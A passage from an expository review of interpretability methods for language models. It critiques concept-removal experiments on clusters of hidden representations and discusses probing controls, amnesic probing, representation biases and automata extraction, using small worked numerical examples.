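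If a cluster's members are spread evenly around their centroid, about half of them will be closer to the boundary than the centroid is. Subtracting the centroid would then flip about half of the labels, whatever concept the cluster represents. LACOAT's flip rates of 44% and 46% are close to this.

Projection gives nearly the same result. Projecting (10, 1.5) out of (10, 1) leaves about (0.07, −0.49), and the label flips again. This removes 99.8% of the vector's squared length. If someone had named the cluster "praise for the acting", it would be misleading to say that removing praise for the acting had changed the label, because almost the whole vector is gone and the classifier is labelling the small remainder.

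Garg and colleagues chose projection over LACOAT's subtraction because they consider it more targeted. That is true when the concept vector contains only the concept, but the choice makes little difference when a large shared component dominates both the concept vector and the hidden representation, as in this example.

The fine-tuned models seem to resemble the example. Hidden representations often point in similar directions (the anisotropy described earlier). The codes that CLVQ-VAE learned for RoBERTa had an average cosine similarity of 0.75 on film reviews and 0.91 on news, so they also share a large component. The probe did worse than chance in only these two of the nine settings where the researchers compared codes. But similar codes alone don't guarantee such a large drop. In a variant of the method, BERT's codes for film reviews had a similarity of 0.76, and removing them lowered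 the probe's accuracy only from 82% to 76%. How closely the codes line up with the classification vector probably matters more.

The confidence changes for VQLC fit the same explanation. If a model is almost certain of its label and the removal makes it give every label the same probability, its confidence will fall from nearly 1 to 0.5 when there are two labels, a change of about 0.5, and to 0.25 when there are four, a change of about 0.75. Confidence changed by 0.47 to 0.50 for RoBERTa and BERT on the tasks with two labels, and by 0.73 to 0.75 on the news task, which has four.

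The choice of which concepts to remove also made little difference. For RoBERTa on film reviews, the change in confidence was 0.493 with VQLC, 0.499 with K-means and 0.484 with LACOAT's hierarchical clusters, although the three methods divide the vectors differently. On the news task, VQLC's result was 0.720 with 200 codes, 0.729 with 400 and 0.712 with 800. CLVQ-VAE's results were similarly stable. After the removal, the probe's accuracy on film reviews was 7.7% with 50 codes, 6.1% with 400 and 10.0% with 1,200. Garg and colleagues list this low sensitivity as a limitation of their test. Fifty codes must stand for much broader concepts than 1,200 do, so a test that gives similar results for both can't show which set of concepts the model uses.

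### Why 6% accuracy is not lost information

Erasing a concept of praise reduced the probe's accuracy from 88% to 6%. Guessing between the two labels would be right about half the time. Reversing all the probe's answers would make them right 94% of the time, which is better than its accuracy on the unaltered vectors, so the altered vectors still contain a great deal of information about the label. The Mila article says that the erasure "left the model unable to tell the review was positive", but this isn't true of the probe.

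In the invented example, projecting the code (10, 1.5) out of the positive review at (10, 1) left a slightly negative vector. Projecting the code (10, −1.5) out of a negative review at (10, −1) leaves (0.07, 0.49), which is slightly positive. Both labels reverse because each code lies further from the boundary than its review, so removing the code moves the vector across the boundary.

The reversal also explains how the altered vectors could reveal the label better than the original ones. Removing the same direction from every review can't add information about the label, but Garg and colleagues remove a different direction from each review, based on the token that contributed most to the model's final prediction. If positive and negative reviews tend to lose different directions, the missing direction indicates the label.

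Their results for an earlier layer support this. When they removed codes from RoBERTa's classification vectors at layer 4, the probe's accuracy on film reviews rose from 54% to 71%. They suggest that the removal may have taken out noise. That is possible, but we would also expect accuracy to rise if the choice of code added information that the layer 4 vectors lacked. On the toxicity task, accuracy at layer 4 fell from 77% to 17%, another reversal.

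The result for news topics has a similar explanation. Guessing among four topics would be right 25% of the time, but the probe was right only 9.9% of the time after the removal, so it was systematically picking wrong topics. When Garg and colleagues instead removed sparse autoencoder features from BERT's vectors on the same task, accuracy fell from 74.6% to 26.6%, which is much closer to the 25% we would expect if the information had been lost.

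### Why random directions are a weak control

The random vectors in the LACOAT study show that shifting RoBERTa's classification vector by that distance isn't enough on its own to flip the label, so the direction of the shift matters. But almost any meaningful direction would flip the label more often than a random one in a space with 768 dimensions.

Projecting out a random direction in such a space removes on average 1/768 of a vector's squared length, or 0.13%, because a random direction is nearly at right angles to any particular vector. The projection in the example removed 99.8%, so the two projections being compared remove very different amounts.

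Subtraction has the same problem. We can extend the example to 768 dimensions by giving the review 766 more coordinates, all zero. The centroid at (10, 1.5) has a length of about 10.1. A random vector of the same length spreads that length over all 768 coordinates, so its second coordinate is typically about 10.1/√768 ≈ 0.36 in size. The label flips only if that coordinate is greater than 1, which happens about 0.3% of the time. The random vectors in the LACOAT study flipped between 0.13% and 0.55% of labels. Simple geometry predicts such low rates, and they would be just as low if the centroid contained nothing specific to the concept.

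### The result that does not fit

Removing a centroid flipped fewer than 9% of labels in natural language inference. It should have flipped many labels here too if it simply emptied the classification vector. Yu and colleagues suspect that it flipped so few because the task requires reasoning over two sentences, which spreads the relevant information across several latent concepts.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with their other results. Most of RoBERTa's final-layer clusters for this task were class-pure, and the classification vector was in a cluster of the predicted label 95% of the time, so the clusters seem to separate the labels fairly well. By that layer, the classification vector must also contain whatever information the model gathered from the two sentences.

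But the low flip rate also counts against the explanation that removal empties the vector. With three labels, removing nearly everything from a vector should change the predicted label more often than not. The centroids for this task may contain only a small part of what separates the labels, perhaps because the vectors in each cluster vary a lot. Researchers could test this by measuring the length of the centroids relative to the classification vectors, and how far each removal moves a vector towards the decision boundary.

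### Comparisons with sparse autoencoders

Garg and colleagues compared CLVQ-VAE with sparse autoencoders trained on the same vectors. For each text, they took the autoencoder's ten strongest features and projected out all ten directions at once. On Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, this never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2%. With CLVQ-VAE, the drop reached 13% on Llama 2 and 30% on Qwen2.5.

The sparse autoencoders did better on BERT. On news topics, one of them lowered the probe's accuracy to 26.6%, compared with 64.9% for CLVQ-VAE. Across the twelve combinations of model and task, CLVQ-VAE gave the lowest accuracy five times, more often than any other method. Ordinary hierarchical clustering did so three times, including twice on Llama 2.

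Garg and colleagues attribute the weak results for sparse autoencoders to concepts being split among features. They tried a second type of autoencoder and again found almost no effect on Llama 2, though it lowered accuracy on one Qwen2.5 task by 16%. Splitting may well be part of the reason, but their autoencoders also subtract an offset, initially the average of the data, from each vector before looking for features. The features can therefore leave out the component that all the vectors share, while a code or centroid includes it. Projecting out ten features might then have less effect than projecting out one code because it removes less of the vector.

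Yu and colleagues compared VQLC with published sparse autoencoders for newer models. In one version, they grouped tokens by their strongest feature and projected out the average hidden representation of each group. On film reviews, this changed Qwen3.5-2B's confidence by 0.058, compared with 0.296 for VQLC. However, this version turns the autoencoder into a clustering method, because it uses the features only to sort tokens into groups.

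The result also weakens the idea that removing any average leaves little in the vector. These averages should contain the shared component too, yet removing them had little effect on Qwen3.5-2B's results for film reviews. Removing concepts found by K-means or hierarchical clustering also had little effect on Qwen2.5's confidence. The idea fits the results for the fine-tuned RoBERTa and BERT models better than those for decoder models.

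In another version, Yu and colleagues used the autoencoder as its designers intended. They set the strongest features to zero, rebuilt the hidden representation from the rest, and ran the model on it. On Qwen3.5-2B, removing five features changed confidence in toxicity detection slightly more than VQLC did (0.327 against 0.304), but flipped half as many labels. On Gemma 3 4B, removing a single feature had more effect than VQLC on news topics (0.197 against 0.180). Some of these effects may come from the rebuilding, since an autoencoder never reproduces a vector exactly. Running the model on a vector rebuilt with all its features would show how much.

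### Controls that would test the concept

The best reply to these objections is a control in Garg and colleagues' appendix. To test whether removing *any* learned code would do as much damage, they removed five other codes from each text, one at a time, and averaged the results. Removing the assigned code had a larger effect in eight of the nine settings they tested. For RoBERTa on film reviews, accuracy was 62.0% after removing the other codes and 5.9% after removing the assigned one. This is much better evidence than a comparison with a random direction, because the other codes also come from the model's own vectors and presumably contain much of the shared component.

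But Garg and colleagues weighted the control towards codes far from the assigned one, which will often belong to the other label. In the invented example, projecting a negative code at (10, −1.5) out of the positive review leaves (0.37, 2.44), which is still positive. Removing the assigned code would therefore do more damage than removing the control codes, even if the codes contained nothing but the label. This may not be the whole explanation, since on average only 69% of the tokens in a code for RoBERTa's film reviews came from one label, though the codes of the most important tokens are probably more one-sided.

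A stricter control would subtract the centroid of another cluster *with the same label*. In the example, a third coordinate, which the classifier ignores, could represent the theme of a review, with 1 for praise of the acting and −1 for praise of the ending. The review is now at (10, 1, 1), its own cluster has its centroid at (10, 1.5, 1), and the positive cluster about endings has its centroid at (10, 1.5, −1). Subtracting the first centroid leaves (0, −0.5, 0), and subtracting the second leaves (0, −0.5, 2). The label flips both times, so the theme can't be the reason. If RoBERTa's labels flipped as often with other clusters of the same label, the experiment would show only that the clusters contain the label.

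Researchers could also compare the cluster with the class-mean direction, which runs from the average of the negative reviews to the average of the positive ones. In the example, this direction is (0, 3, 0), and projecting it out leaves (10, 0, 1), which removes only the information about the label. If removing the cluster has no more effect than removing this direction, the cluster adds nothing to an explanation that already includes the label. To isolate what the cluster might add, researchers could subtract the average of all positive reviews from its centroid and project out the difference. Here the difference is (0, 0, 1), and removing it leaves the label positive, which is the right result for a classifier that ignores the theme.

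A control should also remove about as much of the vector as removing the concept does. It could remove random directions along which the vectors vary as much as they do along the concept's direction, or subtract the average vector of a random group of reviews, half positive and half negative. In the example, this average would be about (10, 0, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 1), so the label stays the same even though most of the vector is gone. If the same subtraction flipped many of RoBERTa's labels, the size of the removal would be enough to explain much of the original result.

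Researchers could also improve the projection itself by subtracting the average of all reviews from both the hidden representation and the concept vector before projecting, then adding the average back afterward. In the original two-coordinate example, this turns (10, 1) into (10, 0), which lies exactly on the boundary. The vector keeps its usual size and loses its information about the label without pointing to the opposite label.

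All these controls could be run at the final layer, but only the output layer comes after it. Even a perfect result there would show only what information the output layer uses, not how the model computed the vector. CLVQ-VAE's test removes codes at layer 8, but then feeds the vector to a probe instead of running the rest of the model. The test therefore can't show whether later layers would restore the missing information from other tokens, or whether they ever used it.

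To test the cluster containing "moved", "touched" and "stirred", researchers would remove the cluster's direction from the vector for "moved" at layer 8, run layers 9 to 12, and record the label the model predicts. If the emotional sense of the word helped the model label the review positive, the probability of "positive" should fall, and by more than when they remove the word's past tense. Removing the cluster's direction from "moved" in a review that says "the studio moved the release date" should make little difference.

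## Information a model holds but does not use

Researchers debated whether models use the information in their hidden representations before anyone tried subtracting cluster centroids from those representations. The debate was mostly about probes, but it also applies to clusters because neither probing nor clustering changes anything inside the model.

### What a probe can memorise

A probe that gets 97% of parts of speech right may be reading grammar from the vectors, or it may have learned to identify each word and assign its usual part of speech. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do by memorisation alone. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "moved" might be tagged as a conjunction wherever it occurs. The random tags follow no rule,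 so a probe can only learn them word by word. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task and define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

They tried several probes on ELMo, an older language model:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
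| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do about equally well on the real task. But the 1,000-unit probe learned meaningless tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about how ELMo represents grammar. Judging by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

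*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. This is a good reason not to treat selectivity as an exact measure of how much grammar the vectors encode. It doesn't make the 1,000-unit probe's results more trustworthy, because that probe clearly had the capacity to memorise.

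Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to other shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the control tasks therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected something besides position.

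The same control would work for clusters. Researchers could give every word a random part of speech and count how many clusters still match a single part of speech. Most of these would be clusters with only a few different words, so the count would show how much of the agreement with linguistic categories is due to such clusters.

### Properties the task does not require

A selective probe is good evidence that a property is encoded. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on tasks for which a chosen property was useless, to test whether models encode only what they need.

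Their main task was natural language inference, which is judging whether one sentence implies another. For one experiment they kept only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, about 70,000 of the 393,000 training pairs. Tense was the same in all of these pairs, so it couldn't help a model tell them apart. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. They then used other sentences to probe both sets of networks for tense, and repeated the experiment with the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object.

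In one of the networks, which reads the sentence in both directions and averages the results, the probe got the tense right 82.9% of the time after ordinary training and 82.8% after training on the past tense alone. Guessing would get 50%. Across four networks and three properties, the probe's accuracy never fell by more than 2.6 points when the property was useless for the task.

Much of the information came from the word vectors the networks started with, which other researchers had trained on a large collection of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors and trained on all the pairs, the probe's accuracy on tense in the same network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. BERT also learns a great deal before fine-tuning, so a cluster of past-tense verbs in a film-review classifier could be left over from pretraining.

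The automatic sorting by tense agreed with the standard labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained in the training data. Ravichander and colleagues used an artificial task that avoids this problem. A network was given two strings of the letters *a* and *b* and had to determine whether they began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a *c* at a random place in half of the strings, which did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect the *c* well above chance, though less well when the network had smaller vectors. A network with spare capacity apparently keeps some information about its input whether or not that information helps with the task.

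None of these networks was a transformer like BERT, so the percentages may not apply to transformers. But one clear case is enough to show that a successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information.

### Removing a property from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the model's hidden representations and measuring how well the model still predicted words. They started from labelled examples of the property and aimed to remove everything a linear classifier could use to recognise it, whereas the clustering tests remove a cluster's average.

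One method trains a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, then removes the directions the classifier uses from every vector by projection. Other directions may still encode the property, so the method trains a new classifier on what is left and removes its directions too. It repeats this until a new classifier is at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

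Suppose past-tense verbs are at (2, 1) and present-tense verbs at (−2, −1), and the first classifier uses only the first coordinate. Projecting out that coordinate leaves the verbs at (0, 1) and (0, −1), which a second classifier can still separate. Removing the second coordinate too puts all the verbs at (0, 0), so no classifier can separate them.

In the main experiment, Elazar and colleagues removed each property from BERT's final vectors, which have 768 numbers each, and let the output layer predict the words. BERT could see the words it was predicting, so its accuracy was 94% before any removal. As a control, they removed the same number of directions, chosen at random.

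| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
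| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The two phrase properties are the clearest examples of information that BERT holds but doesn't use. A probe can detect where phrases start and end, yet removing this information did not make BERT's predictions worse. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used it in earlier layers. This fits their finding that, when BERT predicted hidden words, removing phrase boundaries hurt its predictions most in the middle layers.

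The result for the 12 part-of-speech tags is good evidence that the model uses part of speech. Random removal is a stronger control here than it was for a single centroid, because removing 264 random directions takes away about a third of a vector's squared length. Removing part of speech still did far more damage. When Elazar and colleagues gave the correct tags back to the model as extra input and retrained the output step, accuracy rose to 97.3%. This is above the original 94%, but retraining with the tags also improved the intact model by three or four points. Losing the tags therefore seems to account for nearly all the damage.

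The result for grammatical relations is much weaker. Removing 738 of the 768 directions leaves only 30, and removing 738 random directions hurt BERT's predictions nearly as much. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with hidden words, the procedure called for removing 820 directions, more than the 768 in the vector, and both kinds of removal left BERT at 4.67% accuracy. They conclude that BERT uses grammatical relations to predict words, which is probably true, but this experiment is poor evidence for it.

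Elazar and colleagues also report that a probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much removing that property hurt word prediction. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and word prediction after removal was about 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. With only six properties, even a strong relationship could go undetected. The result also depends on how we score the probes. Always guessing "not a name" would get 86% on names, so the probe's 93.5% is a small improvement. If we instead rank the probes by their improvement over always guessing the most common label, better probes do go with more damage (a correlation of 0.77). Even this may only reflect the number of directions removed, which tends to be larger for properties with many labels. The phrase boundaries are better evidence than either correlation.

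Removing a property also affected BERT's predictions of some hidden words much more than others. Removing the 12 tags lowered its accuracy on nouns from 43% to 34%, but on conjunctions from 78% to 4%. For example, it would predict "rotate" where it had predicted "and". Dalvi and colleagues filtered out conjunctions, among other words, before clustering, so their clusters could not show this information for the words where BERT seems to depend on it most.

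For hidden words, removing the part-of-speech tags did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, but a probe could read the tags accurately only towards the last layers. Someone who used probe accuracy to decide where part of speech matters would have overlooked layer 3.

Even this procedure removes only information that a linear classifier can detect. When Elazar and colleagues removed the tags from one of the first seven layers of BERT while the words stayed visible, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. BERT had evidently rebuilt much of the information from traces that the procedure missed. If removing a property from an early layer has no effect, the model may not use the property, or later layers may have recovered it.

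### Information that outlasts a behaviour

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) compares probes with behaviour throughout the training of two Pythia models, with 410 million and one billion weights.

Early in training, the models' predictions came to resemble plain word frequencies, in which common words are likely whatever the context. The resemblance was closest at step 256 in the smaller model and step 128 in the larger one, out of 143,000 steps. The predictions then moved away from these frequencies, but a probe could still read a word's frequency from the vectors about as well as before. The models may still have used frequency, since a good prediction should combine it with the context.

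Information can also appear before the matching behaviour. In the smaller model, a probe for whether the next verb should be singular or plural improved fastest around step 300, while the model's own accuracy on test sentences of this agreement improved fastest around step 1,400. These times are rough because each saved checkpoint came about twice as far into training as the last, but the gap spans about two checkpoints.

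Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to measure how strongly training acts on a concept. They compared the directions a probe reads with the directions in which small changes to the vector would most affect the model's prediction error. A concept has positive "Concept Energy" if its directions account for more of that sensitivity than random ones would, and by a wider margin than the directions of a control task. Wang and colleagues say that this measures the geometry of the gradients, "not causal reliance", so a positive value doesn't show that the model uses the concept.

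### Information that is used but hard to find

Conversely, a property can matter a lot even if it barely shows up in the vectors. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) give a clear example in *Representation biases*, from an experiment that some of them published the year before. They trained a small network to answer two independent yes-or-no questions about a list of zeros and ones. One answer was a simple linear function of the input, while the other was highly non-linear. The network learned to answer both perfectly on inputs it had not seen.

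In the last layer before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the vectors and the hard one for only about 5%, even though the output step treats both answers the same way, with a linear classifier for each. A plot of the main directions of variation showed clear clusters for the easy feature and no visible pattern for the hard one.

Clustering has the same bias, because K-means and Ward's method both minimise squared distance. Suppose the easy feature sets the first coordinate to 3 or −3, and the hard feature sets the second to 1 or −1. This gives four points: (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). Splitting them by the easy feature leaves a total squared distance to the centroids of 4, compared with 36 for the hard feature. With two clusters, both methods would therefore split by the easy feature, although the output depends equally on both features. Four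 clusters would separate all four points, but in the real network up to about 45% of the variance came from neither feature, so extra clusters might split that variation before separating the hard feature's values.

In the film review, the easy feature could be the words of praise, and the hard one could be how "but" discounts the complaint about the plot. A cluster of praise words would then explain the decision correctly but incompletely, and it would not show what was missing.

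Lampinen and colleagues trace the bias partly to the order of learning. Networks usually learn simple features first, and those tend to take up more of the variance. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The bias also arises because a network can compute a non-linear feature in several ways. To detect that exactly one of two inputs is on, for example, it can check for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first", or check for "at least one" and rule out "both". A mixture of such methods spreads the feature over many directions, so it stands out less in any one. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers.

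Homomorphic encryption is their more extreme example. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A toy version can add two digits, keeping only the last digit of every result. Adding the secret keys 7 and 5 to 3 and 4 encrypts them as 0 and 9. Someone without the keys learns nothing from these digits but can still add them and get 9. Subtracting both keys from 9 gives −3, and adding 10 to return to a single digit gives 7, the sum of 3 and 4. Full versions of the technique can carry out any calculation while keeping every intermediate result encrypted.

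A system can therefore use information at every step even though no ordinary probe or clustering would find it, so a failed search doesn't rule out use in principle. This possibility gives little reason to think that BERT works this way. Lampinen and colleagues note that such calculations are too slow for many practical purposes, and they think that similar limits may push trained networks towards simpler representations.

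Lampinen and colleagues still consider it worthwhile to analyse representations, since the easy feature in their experiment was easy to find and did affect the output. But they doubt that such analysis will lead to complete understanding, because researchers may keep finding the prominent features and overlooking the rest. Interventions help only partly, since researchers usually choose what to change by first looking for patterns with methods such as clustering. They therefore recommend starting from a thorough description of the system's behaviour, because any behaviour that the known features can't explain means a feature is missing.

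### Labelling clusters as input or output

*Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) sorts clusters by whether they seem to be about the text a model has read or the words it is about to predict. This seems more relevant to whether the model uses the information in a cluster than a list of similar words would be.

Specht and colleagues clustered 100,000 tokens at every layer of nine models. They first compressed each vector to 50 numbers with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points close together, then used HDBSCAN to find dense groups of at least 50 points. HDBSCAN can find irregularly shaped groups and, unlike K-means and Ward's method, leaves points outside the dense groups unassigned. The median coverage was 0.447, meaning that in a typical layer more than half of the tokens belonged to no cluster. Coverage fell from about 0.65 in early layers to 0.4 in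 later ones. They consider this good compared with about 0.2 for image models. Leaving tokens unassigned is also less misleading than putting every leftover in a cluster, but an explanation based on these clusters would often leave out the token that mattered.

Mistral Small, a language model, then classified the clusters from two of the studied models. For each cluster, it received up to 20 common tokens, four text excerpts, and the ten words that the studied model most often predicted next. It labeled the cluster "input" if the tokens and their context best explained it, "output" if the predicted words did, and "both" if each supported the interpretation independently.

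| Model | Clusters | Input | Both | Output only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9,398 | 93.4% | 6.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11,496 | 96.3% | 3.7% | 0% |

The absence of "output" labels doesn't show that the clusters have little to do with what the models do next. Mistral received only lists of words and excerpts, and nobody changed a vector to see whether the predictions changed. The instructions also favoured "input", because they described the predicted words as auxiliary evidence and not a direct reading of the layer. That warning was sensible, since the predictions come from the end of the model and the cluster may come from an early layer, but it makes the absence of "output" labels less surprising.

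A cluster can be about the input and still affect the output. In two versions of a related model, Specht and colleagues found a cluster that their labelling model called "Month names". A list of months is easiest to describe by its tokens, so "input" would be the natural label. But a number is likely to come after "March", and the model may well use the information in this cluster to predict one. Conversely, if every token in a cluster were followed by a number, the cluster could be labelled "output" even if the model used other information to predict the number.

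The share of "both" labels rose towards the later layers, as we would expect when a model prepares its prediction. At most, the labels suggest where to look for clusters that affect the output. Specht and colleagues call the labels hypotheses for inspection. They mainly use the clusters to compare models and layers, and this comparison doesn't depend on whether the models use the clusters.

### When a cluster counts as a representation

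Lampinen and colleagues treat a pattern of activity as a representation if researchers can reliably decode information from it and if changing it changes behaviour in the expected way. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), sets three criteria for saying that part of a language model represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property.

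A fuel gauge meets all three conditions. The needle usually varies with the amount of fuel, and the driver relies on it to decide when to stop. It can also misrepresent the fuel level. If it sticks at "full" as the tank empties, the driver passes the petrol station as if the tank were still full. This possibility of error distinguishes what the needle represents from whatever happens to move it.

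The criteria are useful for analysing the review that RoBERTa wrongly labelled negative, which praised Lloyd Bridges for a "decent imitation" of Marlon Brando. Someone might claim that the review's cluster, which grouped "imitation" with "fake" and "parody", represents the complaint that a film is a poor copy.

To test the information criterion, researchers would collect new reviews and check whether tokens in the cluster usually come from such complaints. They should include some reviews that use a word as praise and others that use the same word as criticism. If "imitation" is always in the cluster, even when the reviewer means it as praise, membership may indicate only which word the reviewer used.

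To apply the use criterion, researchers would need to change the part of these vectors that distinguishes them from the vectors of similar words, run the remaining layers, and see whether "negative" becomes less likely in reviews that actually complain of copying.

In the Lloyd Bridges review, the reviewer was not complaining, but the vector was in the complaint cluster and the model answered as if there had been a complaint. This looks like misrepresentation if the cluster stands for complaints. If it stands for copying in general, the vector was correct, because the review does describe an imitation, and the mistake came later, when the model treated copying as a fault.

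Both accounts fit the cluster and the wrong label, but they predict different results on other reviews. If the cluster stands for complaints, most praised impersonations should fall outside it, and the Lloyd Bridges review would be an exception. Moving that review's "imitation" vector to where the model normally puts praised impersonations should then make the label positive. If the cluster stands for copying in general, praised impersonations should usually fall inside it, and researchers would have to look for the mistake in later layers.

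## From groups of states to the steps of a computation

A list of clusters leaves out what the later layers do with a cluster's members, so it can't show whether RoBERTa's mistake on the Lloyd Bridges review began with the cluster or in those layers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare cataloguing a model's features to naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the species interact. To explain an output, researchers also need rules for how one state leads to the next and how the last state leads to the answer.

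A very small machine shows how much the rules add. It reads a string of 0s and 1s from left to right and accepts the string if the number of 1s is even. It needs only two states:

| Current state | Next state after a 0 | Next state after a 1 | Answer if the string ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | Odd | Accept |
| Odd | Odd | Even | Reject |

The machine starts in the state "Even". On the string 1101 it moves to Odd, Even, Even and Odd, and rejects.

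Suppose a network has learned this task and its hidden vectors form two tight clusters. A researcher could name the clusters correctly by looking at the strings that produced each one. She could then predict the network's answers by counting the 1s herself, but the network might compute them differently. The table adds the network's steps. Its four transitions and two answers predict every state and output, even for strings far longer than any she has seen.

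The table is correct only if the same input takes every vector in a cluster to the same next cluster. If a 1 took some "Even" vectors to the "Odd" cluster and left others in "Even", the "Even" cluster would not be a state of the machine, even if its vectors were close together.

### Extracting a machine from a network

In 1996, Omlin and Giles published a way to extract such tables from recurrent networks. They divided the space of hidden vectors into boxes by cutting each dimension into equal intervals. Starting from the network's initial vector, they fed in each possible symbol, noted which box the new vector landed in, and repeated the process from that vector. Each box became a state, and one sample vector from the box determined the state's transitions and answer.

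Their networks had eight hidden values, so two intervals per dimension gave at most 2⁸ = 256 boxes. With 50 hidden values, the same division gives up to 2⁵⁰ boxes, more than a quadrillion. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) tried the method on networks with 50 or more hidden values. After 1,000 seconds it had not produced a complete machine, and the partial machines often had over 60,000 states.

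Other researchers had used K-means clusters as the states. This limits the number of states, but it fixes their boundaries before anyone has looked at the transitions between them. Weiss and colleagues start with the whole space as one group and split it only when the network's behaviour requires it.

One of their test languages accepts a string if it has both an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. The strings "0" and "1" are both rejected, so a first attempt at grouping might put their vectors together. Separately, a learning algorithm called L* builds a candidate machine by running the network on chosen strings. If the candidate gives "0" and "1" different states, there must be some ending that makes it accept one string and reject the other. Adding a 1 to each gives "01", which the candidate rejects, and "11", which it accepts. The researchers then run the network on both. If the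 network also accepts one and rejects the other, the group was too coarse and they split it. If not, the candidate was wrong about at least one of the strings, and L* uses that string to correct it.

This gives a principled way to choose the number of clusters, which neither the elbow method nor the silhouette score could provide for BERT. There should be just enough clusters that the members of each one lead to the same answers.

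Weiss and colleagues recovered the correct machine for all seven languages in a standard set, in under two seconds each. They also trained networks on randomly generated machines with ten states. On strings of up to 1,000 symbols, the extracted machines agreed with their networks at least 99.8% of the time on average.

The extracted rules also revealed mistakes that ordinary testing had missed. A network trained to recognise balanced parentheses made no errors on about 44,600 training strings, but the extraction found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. Another network, trained on simple email addresses, classified all 2,000 of its test strings correctly but accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign.

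K-means did badly on both tasks, even with up to 100 clusters. For parentheses, it produced machines that roughly handled three levels of nesting and accepted some unbalanced strings. For email addresses, its machine rejected everything. K-means probably had enough clusters but drew the boundaries between them in the wrong places. The training strings went up to eleven levels deep, and tracking that depth takes only 13 states, one for each depth from 0 to 11 and one for strings that can no longer be balanced. The boundaries may have been wrong because distance between vectors depended on things other than depth, such as the letter the network had just read.

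The method of Weiss and colleagues has limits too. For the email network, the last complete machine it produced had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. They suspect no small machine could describe what that network had learned.

BERT is harder to describe with rules, because each token's next vector can depend on the vectors of all the others. With 1,000 clusters in a layer, a table of rules for two tokens would need a million rows, and one for the eleven tokens of "The plot is thin, but the ending moved me." would need 10³³. Any usable set of rules would have to leave out most of these combinations, and someone would have to show which ones don't affect the model's computation.

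### Replacing vectors with their centroids

The philosopher Nicholas Shea argued in 2007 that clusters can help explain how some networks classify new samples correctly. A new sample's hidden vector falls in the same cluster as those of familiar samples, and the rest of the network responds to the whole cluster in the same way, so the network classifies the new sample correctly too. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) take up his suggestion that a set of points in a network's state space, rather than a neuron or group of neurons, may carry a representation.

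The part of this argument about later processing is testable. If the rest of the network treats a cluster's members alike, researchers should be able to replace each vector with its cluster's centroid, run the remaining layers, and get nearly the same output.

The two-number classifier from the first section would fail this test. It gives the nearby reviews at (3, 1) and (1, 2) opposite labels. If they form a cluster, its centroid, (2, 1.5), lies on the positive side of the boundary. Replacing both vectors with the centroid therefore removes a difference that the classifier depends on, and makes it label both reviews positive.

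Replacing a vector with its cluster's centroid keeps the component that all the vectors share, unlike subtracting the centroid or projecting it out. But the test is too easy at the final layer of a fine-tuned model, where the centroid will usually fall on the correct side of the decision boundary. Researchers would learn more by testing an earlier layer and comparing the clusters with cruder groups. If two centroids, one for positive reviews and one for negative, preserved the model's outputs as well as 400 did, the finer concepts would add nothing to an explanation of the label.

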